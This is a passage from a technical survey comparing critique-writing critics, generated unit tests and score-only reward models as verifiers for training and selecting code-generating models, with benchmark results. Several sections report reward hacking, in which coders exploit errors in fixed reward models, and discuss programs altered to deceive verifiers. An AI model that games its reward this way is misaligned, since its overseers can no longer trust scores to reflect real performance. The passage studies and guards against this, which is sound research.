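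The training data combined contest problems with repository edits that have runnable tests. On six sets of programming problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% with ExecuCritic and 44.9% with GRPO and execution rewards alone. Prompting an untrained model to act as reviewer gave 41.2%. Using a trained critic only to rerank programs, without reinforcement learning for the coder, gave 42.5%.

The version with a score-only reward model reached 46.5%, so nearly half of the full system's 3.4-point gain over GRPO did not depend on written critiques. With only one round of refinement, the full system reached 46.9%, so most of the remaining difference may come from the extra rounds, in which the coder can read the critiques. The pattern was similar on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software repositories, where the full system resolved 18.3%, the score-only version 16.0% and GRPO alone 14.6%.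 Cao and He repeated their comparison with GRPO over three training runs and found a reliable gain, but they report no such check for the smaller gap between the two kinds of critic.

The critique-writing model was also somewhat better at predicting test results. It scored a random passing program above a random failing one 72.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the score-only model. This is the only one of the three repair studies that compares the two kinds of verifier directly on code, and its results favour written critiques.

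### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

A critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers and wrote down why. Models judged the same pairs and gave their own reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether those reasons covered the same main points as the human critique. Among the correct choices, the critique was unsound in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter critic trained with reinforcement learning. In one example, a critic correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but said both were factually accurate, whereas the human reviewer had rejected the second for its historical errors.

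Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many that a model rarely finds the right one through invalid reasoning, and they saw very few such cases. A model that guesses between two answers is right about half the time. If the reward depends only on the choice, training strengthens the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess as much as good reasoning. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a valid critique that makes different points from the human one counts as unsound. The automatic check agreed with hand labels about nine times in ten, but on only 49 examples.

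Wang and colleagues therefore reward the reasons as well. A critic earns 0 for the wrong choice, however good its critique looks. For the right choice it earns 1, plus a bonus if its main points overlap enough with those in the human critique. The overlap measure penalises both missing and extra points, because critics learned to exploit a reward that counted only the human points they covered. Since few datasets include human critiques, they also train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for a critique where no human critique exists. MetaRM returns a single number, so a score-only model is again used to train a critic, as with CriticGPT. The researchers have to keep training it alongside the critic, because its scores become less accurate as the critic's writing changes.

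The bonus raised a seven-billion-parameter critic's average accuracy on seven sets of paired answers from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Wang and colleagues print 64.8%, but their seven results average 63.4%.) The effect was larger on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. The model that wrote the programs solved 77.1% of the problems without selection. When selecting the best of eight programs, a critic trained only on the final choice lowered this to 75.0%, while the critic trained with the bonus raised it to 86.0%. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote programs using only the changes the critiques called for. It solved 82.3% with critiques from the critic trained only on the final choice and 87.2% with critiques from the critic trained with the bonus.

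A verdict on a program is also either pass or fail, so a critic trained on test results can be right by luck. ExecuCritic partly guards against this by training the critic to name the type of failure, though that is much less than a full explanation. CTRL's reward is harder to earn by guessing because the revised program has to pass every test, but CTRL does not check the critique itself either. If the coder ignores a mistaken critique and finds the real fault on its own, the critique still earns the full reward.

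## Generated unit tests as verification

Test generators write unit tests that a computer can run, instead of critiques in prose. Only a generative verifier can do this, because writing a unit test requires inventing an input and stating the output that a correct program would return for it.

The expected output of a unit test is harder to generate than the input. Older software tools already generate inputs, by random search or by analysing the code. But as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, these tools can usually detect only crashes and changes from a program's earlier behaviour. The faulty median program never crashes on a list that contains numbers, so a tool that looks for crashes would miss the fault. A language model can work out from the task description that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5.

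Researchers disagree about how hard it is to write a correct test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is much easier than solving the problem, because the model can choose an input small enough to work through by hand. In one of their examples, a program has to split a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first elements is as small as possible. Their model chose the list 2, 3, 4, 1, wrote out all three possible splits and took the smallest sum, which is 6, so it did not need an algorithm that works for long lists. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, think that predicting the output takes about as much reasoning as writing the program. The difficulty probably depends on the input. The output is easy to predict for a simple input, but a wrong program often handles simple inputs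 correctly too.

A program is correct only if it returns the right output for every permitted input. Failing one valid test therefore proves the program wrong, but passing any number of tests leaves other inputs untried. The proof holds only if the test's expected output is right and the task accepts no other output. If the task accepts several, a test that expects one of them will fail some correct programs. Anyone can rerun the test to confirm the failure, whoever wrote it.

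### Counting passes

To select a program, a system runs *n* candidate programs on *m* tests and keeps the one that passes the most.

This example uses three candidates for the median task. P1 is correct, P2 returns the lower middle element when the length is even, and P3 averages the middle elements without sorting first. The last column gives each candidate's running total of passes.

| Test | Is the expected output right? | P1 | P2 | P3 | Totals |
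|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] → 2 | Yes | pass | pass | fail | 1, 1, 0 |
| [1,2,3,4] → 2.5 | Yes | pass | fail | pass | 2, 1, 1 |
| [5] → 5 | Yes | pass | pass | pass | 3, 2, 2 |
| [4,1,3,2] → 2 | No, it should be 2.5 | fail | pass | pass | 3, 3, 3 |
| [2,9,4,7] → 5.5 | Yes | pass | fail | fail | 4, 3, 3 |
| [6,8] → 6 | No, it should be 7 | fail | pass | fail | 4, 4, 3 |

P1 leads after three valid tests. The fourth test is faulty because it expects the lower middle element, which is what P2 returns. P3 also passes it, by coincidence, because it averages 1 and 3 without sorting the list first, and all three programs are now tied. The fifth test is valid, and P1 leads again. The sixth test makes the same error as the fourth, and P2 ties with P1. With one more such test, the system would choose P2.

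If the fourth test had instead expected 3.5, perhaps because of an arithmetic slip, all three programs would have failed it and their ranking would not have changed. Wrong programs rarely return the particular wrong value that a slip produces, so enough valid tests will outweigh independent errors. Adding tests does not correct for errors that the tests share with a program, because each new test can repeat them. Shared errors are a particular risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests, or when the problem statement is ambiguous. Tasks with a yes-or-no answer are also vulnerable, because a wrong expected output matches every program that gets that input wrong.

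### When the count can be trusted

Wang, Yang and colleagues give a formula for "reward precision", the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one. Let *v* be the chance that a generated test is valid, *s* the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and *t* the chance that it passes a faulty one. They assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every faulty one.

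Each new test then changes the correct program's lead in one of three ways. The lead grows by 1 if the test is valid and the wrong program fails it, which has probability v(1 − s). It shrinks by 1 if the test is faulty and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − v)t. Otherwise it stays the same. The average change is

μ = v(1 − s) − (1 − v)t

If the tests are independent, the correct program's lead after *m* tests will be close to mμ, where μ is its expected lead per test. As *m* grows, the correct program becomes almost certain to win if μ is positive and almost certain to lose if μ is negative. For positive μ, the chance of the right ranking is provably at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8).

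The median example fits the formula. Four of the six tests are valid, so *v* is 2/3. P2 passes half of the valid tests and both faulty ones, so μ = 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, a tie. P3 passes half of the valid tests and half of the faulty ones, so μ is 1/6, which over six tests gives P1 a lead of one pass.

The formula shows that the ranking depends heavily on whether wrong programs and faulty tests share the same errors. In one of the paper's experiments, wrong programs passed 36.5% of valid tests and 9.1% of faulty ones. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are valid, so even a mostly faulty set could rank programs correctly. If wrong programs had passed every faulty test, more than 61% of the tests would have had to be valid.

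The guarantee is very loose for small numbers of tests. For 16 tests with v = 0.7, s = 0.4 and t = 0.1, its lower bound on the chance of ranking the correct program above a given wrong one is only 26%, although the true chance under the same assumptions is above 99%. The bigger problem is that it assumes the tests are independent. A model that misreads the task in one test may well misread it in most of the others, and then writing more tests will not help.

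### Writing more tests

Chen and colleagues introduced CodeT, an early system of this kind, in 2022. It prompts an existing language model to write tests and needs no training or reference programs. To guard against faulty tests, it checks how well each program agrees with the other candidate programs as well as with the tests.

To test how much the number of tests matters, Ma and colleagues generated 200 programs and 100 tests for each problem in HumanEval+. More tests made selection among the programs more accurate for every combination of models they tried, and the gains were largest on harder problems. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using all 100 raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 points for programs by the stronger Llama3-70B.

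The researchers then trained a smaller test generator, CodeRM-8B, so that writing many tests would take less compute. They had Llama3.1-70B write tests for existing programming problems and checked each test by running it on a reference program. They used the error messages to repair faulty tests and discarded tests that failed to reject wrong programs from a weaker model. They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on the remaining tests to produce CodeRM-8B. This method needs a correct reference program for every training problem.

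The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among 100 programs. MBPP+ is another set of short Python problems. CodeT used tests from Llama3.1-70B, with the same budget of 100 model calls as the two methods below it.

| Selection method | Llama3-8B, HumanEval+ | Llama3-8B, MBPP+ | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.58 | 49.20 | 82.96 | 71.59 |
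| ArmoRM, a score-only reward model | 62.20 | 48.40 | 83.50 | 69.00 |
| CodeT | 65.30 | 59.20 | 85.30 | 73.40 |
| Counting passes, tests by Llama3.1-70B | 72.04 | 65.26 | 85.45 | 74.96 |
| Counting passes, tests by CodeRM-8B | 72.01 | 66.71 | 86.38 | 75.20 |

Tests beat the score-only model, ArmoRM, in every column, and on MBPP+ ArmoRM did worse than a random choice. But ArmoRM is a general-purpose reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence about score-only models trained to recognise correct programs. Tests helped much less on LiveCodeBench, where CodeRM-8B raised Llama3-8B's result from 11.98% to 15.21%.

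CodeRM-8B also did slightly better than its much larger teacher, Llama3.1-70B, in three of the four columns, although its individual tests were worse. A single test by CodeRM-8B classified programs correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 73.7% for Llama3.1-70B. With 100 tests combined, CodeRM-8B reached 80.5% and Llama3.1-70B 78.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's tests are more diverse, which would fit the formula because varied tests are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

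Giving more tests to harder problems added at most about half a percentage point on MBPP+ with a fixed budget. A small classifier predicted each problem's difficulty from the hidden states of a language model.

### Training the coder and the tester together

Reference programs take a lot of work to collect. CURE, a method by Wang, Yang and colleagues, needs only a set of trusted tests for each training problem. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem, and the system runs every program on both the new tests and the trusted ones. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests, and its reward is the number of trusted tests it passes.

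The reward for a generated test is an estimate of μ from the same table. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. In the median example, [2,9,4,7] → 5.5 would get 2 because both wrong programs fail it, and [5] → 5 would get 0 because neither does. The faulty test [4,1,3,2] → 2 would get −2 because both wrong programs pass it, and the harmless slip [4,1,3,2] → 3.5 would get 0 because neither does.

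A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, but the test [5] → 5 would then earn as much as [2,9,4,7] → 5.5. In an experiment with this simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of faulty ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's reward.

The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before and after training on 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems. The last column gives results when 16 generated tests are used to choose among 16 programs.

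| Benchmark | Valid tests | Solved with one program | Solved with the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| Codeforces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

Training roughly doubled the average share of valid tests, from 40% to 83%, but the benefit of selection grew much less. Choosing the best of 16 programs added an average of 9.4 points over a single program before training and 11.7 after. On LiveBench, selection added 15.3 points before training, when only 28% of the tests were valid, and 12.7 after. This may be partly because better programs leave less for selection to gain. Most of the untrained model's faulty tests also seem to have been the harmless kind that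 nearly every program fails. On Codeforces, where only a fifth of the tests had been valid, the benefit of selection rose from 5.2 to 13.8 points. The best-of-16 results come from a single run on each benchmark, so small differences may be noise.

A smaller, 4-billion-parameter CURE model also wrote tests for programs by other models. GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 results were 5.5 points higher on average with these tests than with its own. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved about as much when trained with rewards from the generated tests as with rewards from labelled ones. However, the CURE model takes thousands of tokens to write each test, and the resulting delay is one of the main arguments for score-only models.

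A test's usefulness depends on more than its validity, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found with *RLAnything*. Their system trains separate models to write programs and tests. It also makes a training problem harder when the coder solves it in more than 80% of attempts, and easier when the coder solves it in fewer than 20%. On LiveCodeBench, these adjustments barely changed the share of valid tests, which was 81.6% with them and 81.4% without. But the tests' accuracy at identifying whether a program was correct rose from 49.0% to 55.2%.

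### Tests aimed at one program

CURE generates tests from the problem alone, so one set of tests can check every candidate. A generator can instead be given a particular program and try to produce an input that breaks it. UTGen (Prasad et al., 2025), designed for automated debugging, was trained to do this by imitating example tests. When a valid test exposes a fault, it gives the model repairing the program the correct output. UTGen's training data requires correct reference programs to supply the expected outputs.

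Li and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of faulty programs limits what a test generator can learn. Their system, ATGen, trains the generator with reinforcement learning and keeps replacing the faulty programs with harder ones. The generator reads a problem and a wrong program and writes one test. It earns one reward if a reference program confirms the expected output, another if the valid test also exposes the fault, and a third for using the right format. Once the generator can expose the fault in a program, GPT-4o-mini writes new programs until one passes the generated test but fails the human-written tests. GPT-4o-mini gets only the problem statement and no instruction to plant a bug, so that its mistakes resemble the ones models make naturally.

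ATGen therefore needs both reference programs and human-written tests. The table shows results for 911 wrong programs written for problems from Codeforces and APPS, a collection of programming problems. Both columns are percentages of all tests.

| Test generator | Valid tests | Valid tests that expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.56 | 14.37 |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.83 | 16.24 |
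| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16 | 23.38 |
| ATGen, 7B, with fixed faulty programs | 71.56 | 34.02 |
| ATGen, 7B, with harder programs added | 74.42 | 36.99 |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and the harder programs added about three points in each column. For the hardest third of the faulty programs, only 21% of ATGen's tests were valid and exposed the fault.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues bears on how hard it is to state the expected output. When they rewarded the generator for finding inputs that break the program, whether or not the expected output was right, 62.6% of its inputs broke the program but only 44.7% of its expected outputs were right. When they rewarded only tests that met both conditions, 47.5% of the inputs broke the program and 67.7% of the expected outputs were right. About 30% of tests met both conditions under either reward. Inputs that expose faults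 are often unusual, and their correct outputs are harder to work out. This supports Li and colleagues' view for the tests that matter most, even if a model can write simple valid tests without solving the problem.

ATGen's tests also helped to select programs on APPS. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% for UTGen's tests and 38.33% for human-written tests. Using more than ten tests brought no gain. Li and colleagues think this is because the training rewards a single effective test and does not reward variety among tests.

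UTRL, another system from 2025, trains a test generator and a code generator against each other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *RLAC*, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, which also works for tasks other than code. They start from a simple identity. If R is 1 when a program passes a test and 0 when it fails, then

program is correct = minimum of R over all valid tests

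If a critic could always find the hardest test, one test would settle whether a program was correct. To approach this ideal, RLAC trains a critic to read a program and propose a test that the program is likely to fail. An outside validator checks the result. The critic is rewarded if the test is valid and the program fails it, and the coder is rewarded if the critic does not find a fault. Both rewards therefore depend on the validator. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the trained model was less accurate than the untrained one.

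For code, the RLAC paper compares RLAC with rewards from the tests supplied with the training problems and with rewards from AceCodeRM-7B, a score-only reward model. The scores below are averages over several programming benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Score-only reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
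| Tests supplied with the problems | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC led by less than one point, but it used only 2,000 training problems, while the other two methods used about 22,000. It ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the method that used the supplied tests. Training with the score-only reward model made the base model worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the coder learning to exploit errors in a reward model that stays fixed while the programs change.

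A fixed critic has a similar weakness. Without further training, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the coder learned to avoid the faults the critic usually tested for. With continued training, the share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final coder was less clear. It solved 93.3% of HumanEval's 164 problems with the continually trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems.

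### A very small test generator

Test generators don't have to be large. *CVeDRL*, by Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), has only 0.6 billion parameters. They train it by reinforcement learning on CodeRM's collection of more than 50,000 problems, and treat the programs supplied with those problems as correct. The reward is negative if a test crashes or the reference program fails it. If the reference program passes, the reward depends on branch coverage *c*, the share of the program's alternative paths that the test runs:

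reward for coverage = (exp(αc) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1)

The constant α controls how much the last few branches count. With α = 3, for example, a test that covers half the branches gets a reward of 0.18 and one that covers 90% gets 0.73, so over a quarter of the reward is for covering the last 10% of branches. This encourages the model to test unusual cases. Passing tests also get a higher reward when the reference program is complex.

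CVeDRL selected programs at least as well as CodeRM-8B. With Llama3-8B's programs for HumanEval+, both reached 72.1%. With GPT-4o-mini's programs for MBPP+, CVeDRL reached 76.9% and CodeRM-8B 75.2%. The tie is surprising because Shi and colleagues found that 86% of CVeDRL's tests on HumanEval+ were valid, compared with only 33% of CodeRM-8B's. CodeRM-8B's tests have more chances to contain an error because each includes about seven checks, while CVeDRL's include between two and three. These errors apparently did little damage to the ranking when up to 100 tests were counted. CVeDRL came close to its best result with only about ten tests.

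Shi and colleagues report that CVeDRL is more than 20 times faster than CodeRM-8B, but that figure compares the models' tokens per second divided by their number of parameters. The measured delay was 0.66 seconds for CVeDRL and 1.78 seconds for CodeRM-8B, which makes CVeDRL about 2.7 times faster.

Their theory is more cautious than CURE's about faulty tests. With a very large number of tests, it requires at least 1 / (1 + *c*) of them to be valid, where *c* is the tests' branch coverage. That is half at full coverage and two-thirds if the tests reach half the branches. CURE's formula gives the same threshold if wrong programs pass every faulty test and *c* equals the chance that a valid test catches a wrong program. The first assumption is the worst case of shared errors, so this threshold is safer than the 13% calculated earlier.

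The second assumption is harder to defend. The faulty median program has no branches, so the test [5] → 5 runs all of its code without revealing the fault. A reference program that handles odd and even lengths separately would lead the generator to test both, but one that always averages the two middle positions would not. A test can increase coverage only by running existing code, and the fault in P2 is a missing case.

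## The case that scores are enough

Some researchers prefer to use a score-only reward model to judge code at inference time instead of writing tests. They claim that scores are enough for selecting programs and training coding models, but not for repairing code.

The argument that scores are enough starts from the supply of tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that verified tests come mainly from programming contests, and that larger collections rely on tests written by language models. In one such collection, rStarCoder, a model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the outputs that most of them agree on become the expected outputs. Hard inputs tend to drop out because the solutions disagree about them. One rStarCoder problem asks how many ways there are to plant a flowerbed, for values of *n* from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program whose running time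 grows exponentially therefore passes every test, even though it would time out on the larger values.

Running tests is also slow, and the usual pass-or-fail result gives GRPO no training signal when all eight programs for a problem fail. A reward model needs only one forward pass per program and can still rank the eight failures. This helps only if the ranking is sensible, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even tiny differences produce full-sized updates.

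Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add in *Themis* that most real code depends on other files and libraries and can't run by itself. Tests of a program's output also don't show whether its code is readable.

### How CodeScaler learns to score

Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base as a coder using GRPO with execution rewards. The 24,000 training problems came from DeepCoder, where every problem has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all. The coder wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers saved them with their test results. They discarded the programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps. From the rest, they formed 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and one for the same problem that failed at least one.

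They continued training SkyworkRM, an existing eight-billion-parameter general-purpose reward model, on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also added pairs, in a proportion of about 30%, in which the worse answer was a program written for a different problem. Without these, the model might reward good-looking code regardless of the task, and a coding model trained against it could exploit that. The extra pairs raised the chance of ranking a matching program above a mismatched one from 91.1% to 99.0% on held-out examples.

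When CodeScaler trains a coder, there is no execution to catch code that doesn't parse, and a reward model may give broken code a high score. The system therefore accepts an answer only if it contains a single block of code that passes a syntax check. If *r* is the raw score, the reward is

reward = ln(1 + e^r) for valid code, and 0 for invalid code

The logarithm is always positive, so any valid program earns more than an invalid one. A raw score of −0.8 becomes 0.37, and 5 becomes 5.01. Without the conversion, a weak program scoring −0.8 would earn less than a syntax error.

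### Training coders with scores

The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct after training, averaged over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. Before training, the smaller coder averaged 24.96% and the larger one 31.79%.

| Training problems | 8B coder, execution reward | 8B coder, CodeScaler | 14B coder, execution reward | 14B coder, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
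| DeepCoder, with verified tests | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode, with tests by GPT-4o | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder, with tests chosen by agreement | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler won all six comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. These results are the best evidence that a score can replace execution as a training reward, but they fit the argument about scarce tests less well. If weak tests were the main problem with execution rewards, CodeScaler's advantage should be largest on the two collections with weaker tests. For the larger coder, it was largest on DeepCoder, which had the best tests. Generated tests may also be better than this argument implies, since Wang and colleagues found that CURE's tests trained a coder about as well as labelled tests did.

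Zhu and colleagues credit the gains to the denser reward. That is plausible, but they did not try rounding CodeScaler's scores to 0 or 1, which would have separated the effect of density from the effect of everything else the reward model had learned. The comparison also leaves out some of the training involved. The researchers had to complete a run with execution rewards to obtain the training pairs, and then train the reward model and a new coder.

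Earlier reward models did worse than execution. On DeepCoder, the smaller coder reached 29.33% with SkyworkRM and 33.19% with AceCodeRM, a reward model built for code. The larger coder reached 35.08% and 38.17%. *ACECODER* (2025), the paper that introduced AceCodeRM, had already reported that training a coder with a reward model can worsen its results, and attributed this to reward hacking, in which the coder learns to earn high scores without writing better programs.

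CodeScaler is SkyworkRM with further training, so comparing the two shows where the improvement came from. Adding the syntax check and the converted reward to SkyworkRM raised the smaller coder's average from 29.3% to 32.0%, and replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it further to 38.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training pairs, which reflect the test results.

A score can also supply rewards for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems and added them to the 24,000 from DeepCoder. Training on this mixture improved the smaller coder by 14.64 points over its untrained version, about one point more than the 13.60 it gained from DeepCoder alone. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the 14.64-point gain came "without requiring any test cases". Training on the same mixture collapsed when SkyworkRM supplied the rewards.

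Reward hacking did not appear when one run on DeepCoder was extended from 250 to 650 steps, as the scores and the share of correct programs both kept rising. However, CodeScaler is biased towards longer programs. When it ranked a wrong program first, that program was on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. In one example, the task is to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls (1) in a row to the right of the white balls (0). CodeScaler gave a correct 278-character program a score of 3.97, but gave 7.53 to a 661-character program that moves the black balls to the left. A single test with the input 100 would tell the two programs apart, since the correct one returns 2 and the longer one returns 0.

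### Selecting programs quickly

The reward model CodeScaler ranked a random correct program above a random incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and its top choice from eight programs was correct 79.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured both figures on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder problems during training. CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same source, so the figures may be too high for unfamiliar problems or programs by other models. CodeScaler did improve results for models from other families. On CodeContests, using it to choose the best of eight programs raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 18.41% to 25.10% and Llama-3.1-8B from 15.90% to 21.76%, larger gains than either earlier reward model achieved.

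Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler is about as accurate at selecting from eight programs as CURE, which uses generated tests. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote both the programs and the tests for this comparison. CURE reached 43.63% on LiveCodeBench. In a separate comparison of two versions of CodeScaler, the standard version scored 41.29% on the same benchmark, which would put it about two points behind. But Zhu and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the programs for that comparison. The standard version also averages 42.88% over the four benchmarks there and 44.15% in another part of the paper, so the settings may differ. They chart the results for all four benchmarks but do not state the gaps, so the claim of comparable accuracy is less secure than the claim about speed.

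On 467 Codeforces problems, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight programs, while CURE, which had to write eight tests and run each program on all of them, took 3.20 seconds. Both figures exclude the time spent writing the programs, so the whole process would speed up by less than the tenfold difference suggests. Running the tests alone took 1.1 seconds per problem, so CodeScaler would have been faster on this hardware even if the tests had already existed.

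### Why equally good selectors can differ as rewards

Software agents fix issues in real repositories by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. Testing each attempt requires a working copy of the repository, which makes a score more attractive here than for contest problems. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained SWE-RM, a single-token verifier that reads the full record of an attempt and the resulting code change, then outputs YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. SWE-RM can read 256,000 tokens because the records are long, and a model limited to 32,000 could score only 12.5% of them.

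On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository issues, choosing the best of 32 attempts with SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The better of two verifiers that ran generated tests reached 67.6%. An earlier score-only verifier reached 66.2%, below the single-attempt result, so leaving out execution did not by itself improve selection. SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 attempts, and Shum and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew.

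They also found that good selection does not guarantee a good training reward. Verifier A improved selection by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5, but the agent trained with A improved steadily while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. A verifier can put a correct attempt first and still score many failures above other correct attempts.

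Shum and colleagues therefore measured two more properties. The first was the AUC, which is the chance that a verifier scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second was calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of attempts scored 0.9 should succeed. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

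Their theoretical claim that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average update as the true result overstates what calibration can do. If half of all attempts succeed, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from it. A useful reward must also separate successes from failures. The experiment doesn't show whether calibration or separation mattered more, because verifiers A and B differed in both. They were trained on the same amount of data, but A's contained two successes for every failure and came from several agents and collections, while B's contained four failures for every success and came from one collection.

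SWE-RM gave its best training results when combined with tests. In the combined reward, an attempt that resolves the issue earns 1 plus its score, and a completed attempt that does not resolve it earns only its score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a failure can never earn more than a success, and the score affects only the ranking within each group. The combination reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. On four other sets of agent tasks, SWE-RM alone and tests alone were within 1.3 points of each other, and the combination was best on all four.

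### Scoring qualities that tests miss

Paul and colleagues make a broader case for scores. Their Themis models compare programs in eight languages on correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The user names the criterion in the prompt, and the model returns one number. The training data contains more than 350,000 pairs, and the models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The table shows how often three models of the same size chose the better program in Themis's own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

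| Criterion | Themis, 8B | CodeScaler, 8B | SkyworkRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 91.75 | 87.42 | 87.25 |
| Speed | 83.65 | 61.27 | 64.63 |
| Memory use | 92.04 | 72.32 | 71.63 |
| Readability | 86.06 | 73.45 | 75.05 |

Themis has an advantage on this benchmark because many of the training and benchmark pairs came from the same process for mining GitHub code changes, although from different repositories and dates. Even so, the results show how narrow the other models are. Training a model to recognise correct programs does not teach it to recognise fast ones. When Paul and colleagues trained a version of Themis on correctness alone, it scored 90.31% on correctness but only 58.76% on speed.

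The benchmark is also an independent check on CodeScaler. Despite its extra training, CodeScaler scored about the same as SkyworkRM on correctness, because the benchmark includes bug fixes from ordinary repositories as well as contest programs. The extra training helped more on pairs altered to deceive a verifier. On the Python versions of these pairs, CodeScaler chose correctly 75% of the time and SkyworkRM 58%. CodeScaler's large gains as a training reward may therefore come more from its resistance to exploitation and its focus on contest problems than from a better general ability to judge correctness.

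Language models that wrote out their scores did badly on this benchmark. One with 14 billion parameters chose the correct program in only 56.8% of pairs. Paul and colleagues blame the coarse scale of written scores, which makes similar programs hard to separate. The same model fell to 32% on memory use, well below chance, which suggests that ties counted as errors. These results are a good argument for a numerical output for ranking programs, but Themis does not compare its scores with those of a critic trained on repairs or with generated tests.

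### Where the labels come from

CodeScaler can score a program without running it because it was trained on the results of running other programs. All of its pass-or-fail labels came from DeepCoder's verified tests. Most of the other code models also learned from tests.

| Model | Source of the training labels | Did tests supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler | Results on DeepCoder's verified tests | Yes |
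| AceCodeRM | Share of generated tests passed | Yes |
| SWE-RM | Repository tests that a correct fix should make pass | Yes |
| Themis | GitHub changes checked by several language models, contest data and inserted bugs | In part |
| CodeRM-NT | Search guided by a language model acting as judge | No |
| SkyworkRM | General preference data | No |

The quality of the tests affects the quality of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs labelled by KodCode's tests, which GPT-4o wrote. They then used each version to train the smaller coder on rStarCoder.

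| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler with labels from DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
| CodeScaler with labels from KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Execution on rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

With the weaker labels, CodeScaler lost its advantage over execution on two of the three benchmarks. The two versions were also trained on different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. *ACECODER* provides similar evidence, since filtering out bad generated tests markedly improved its reward model.

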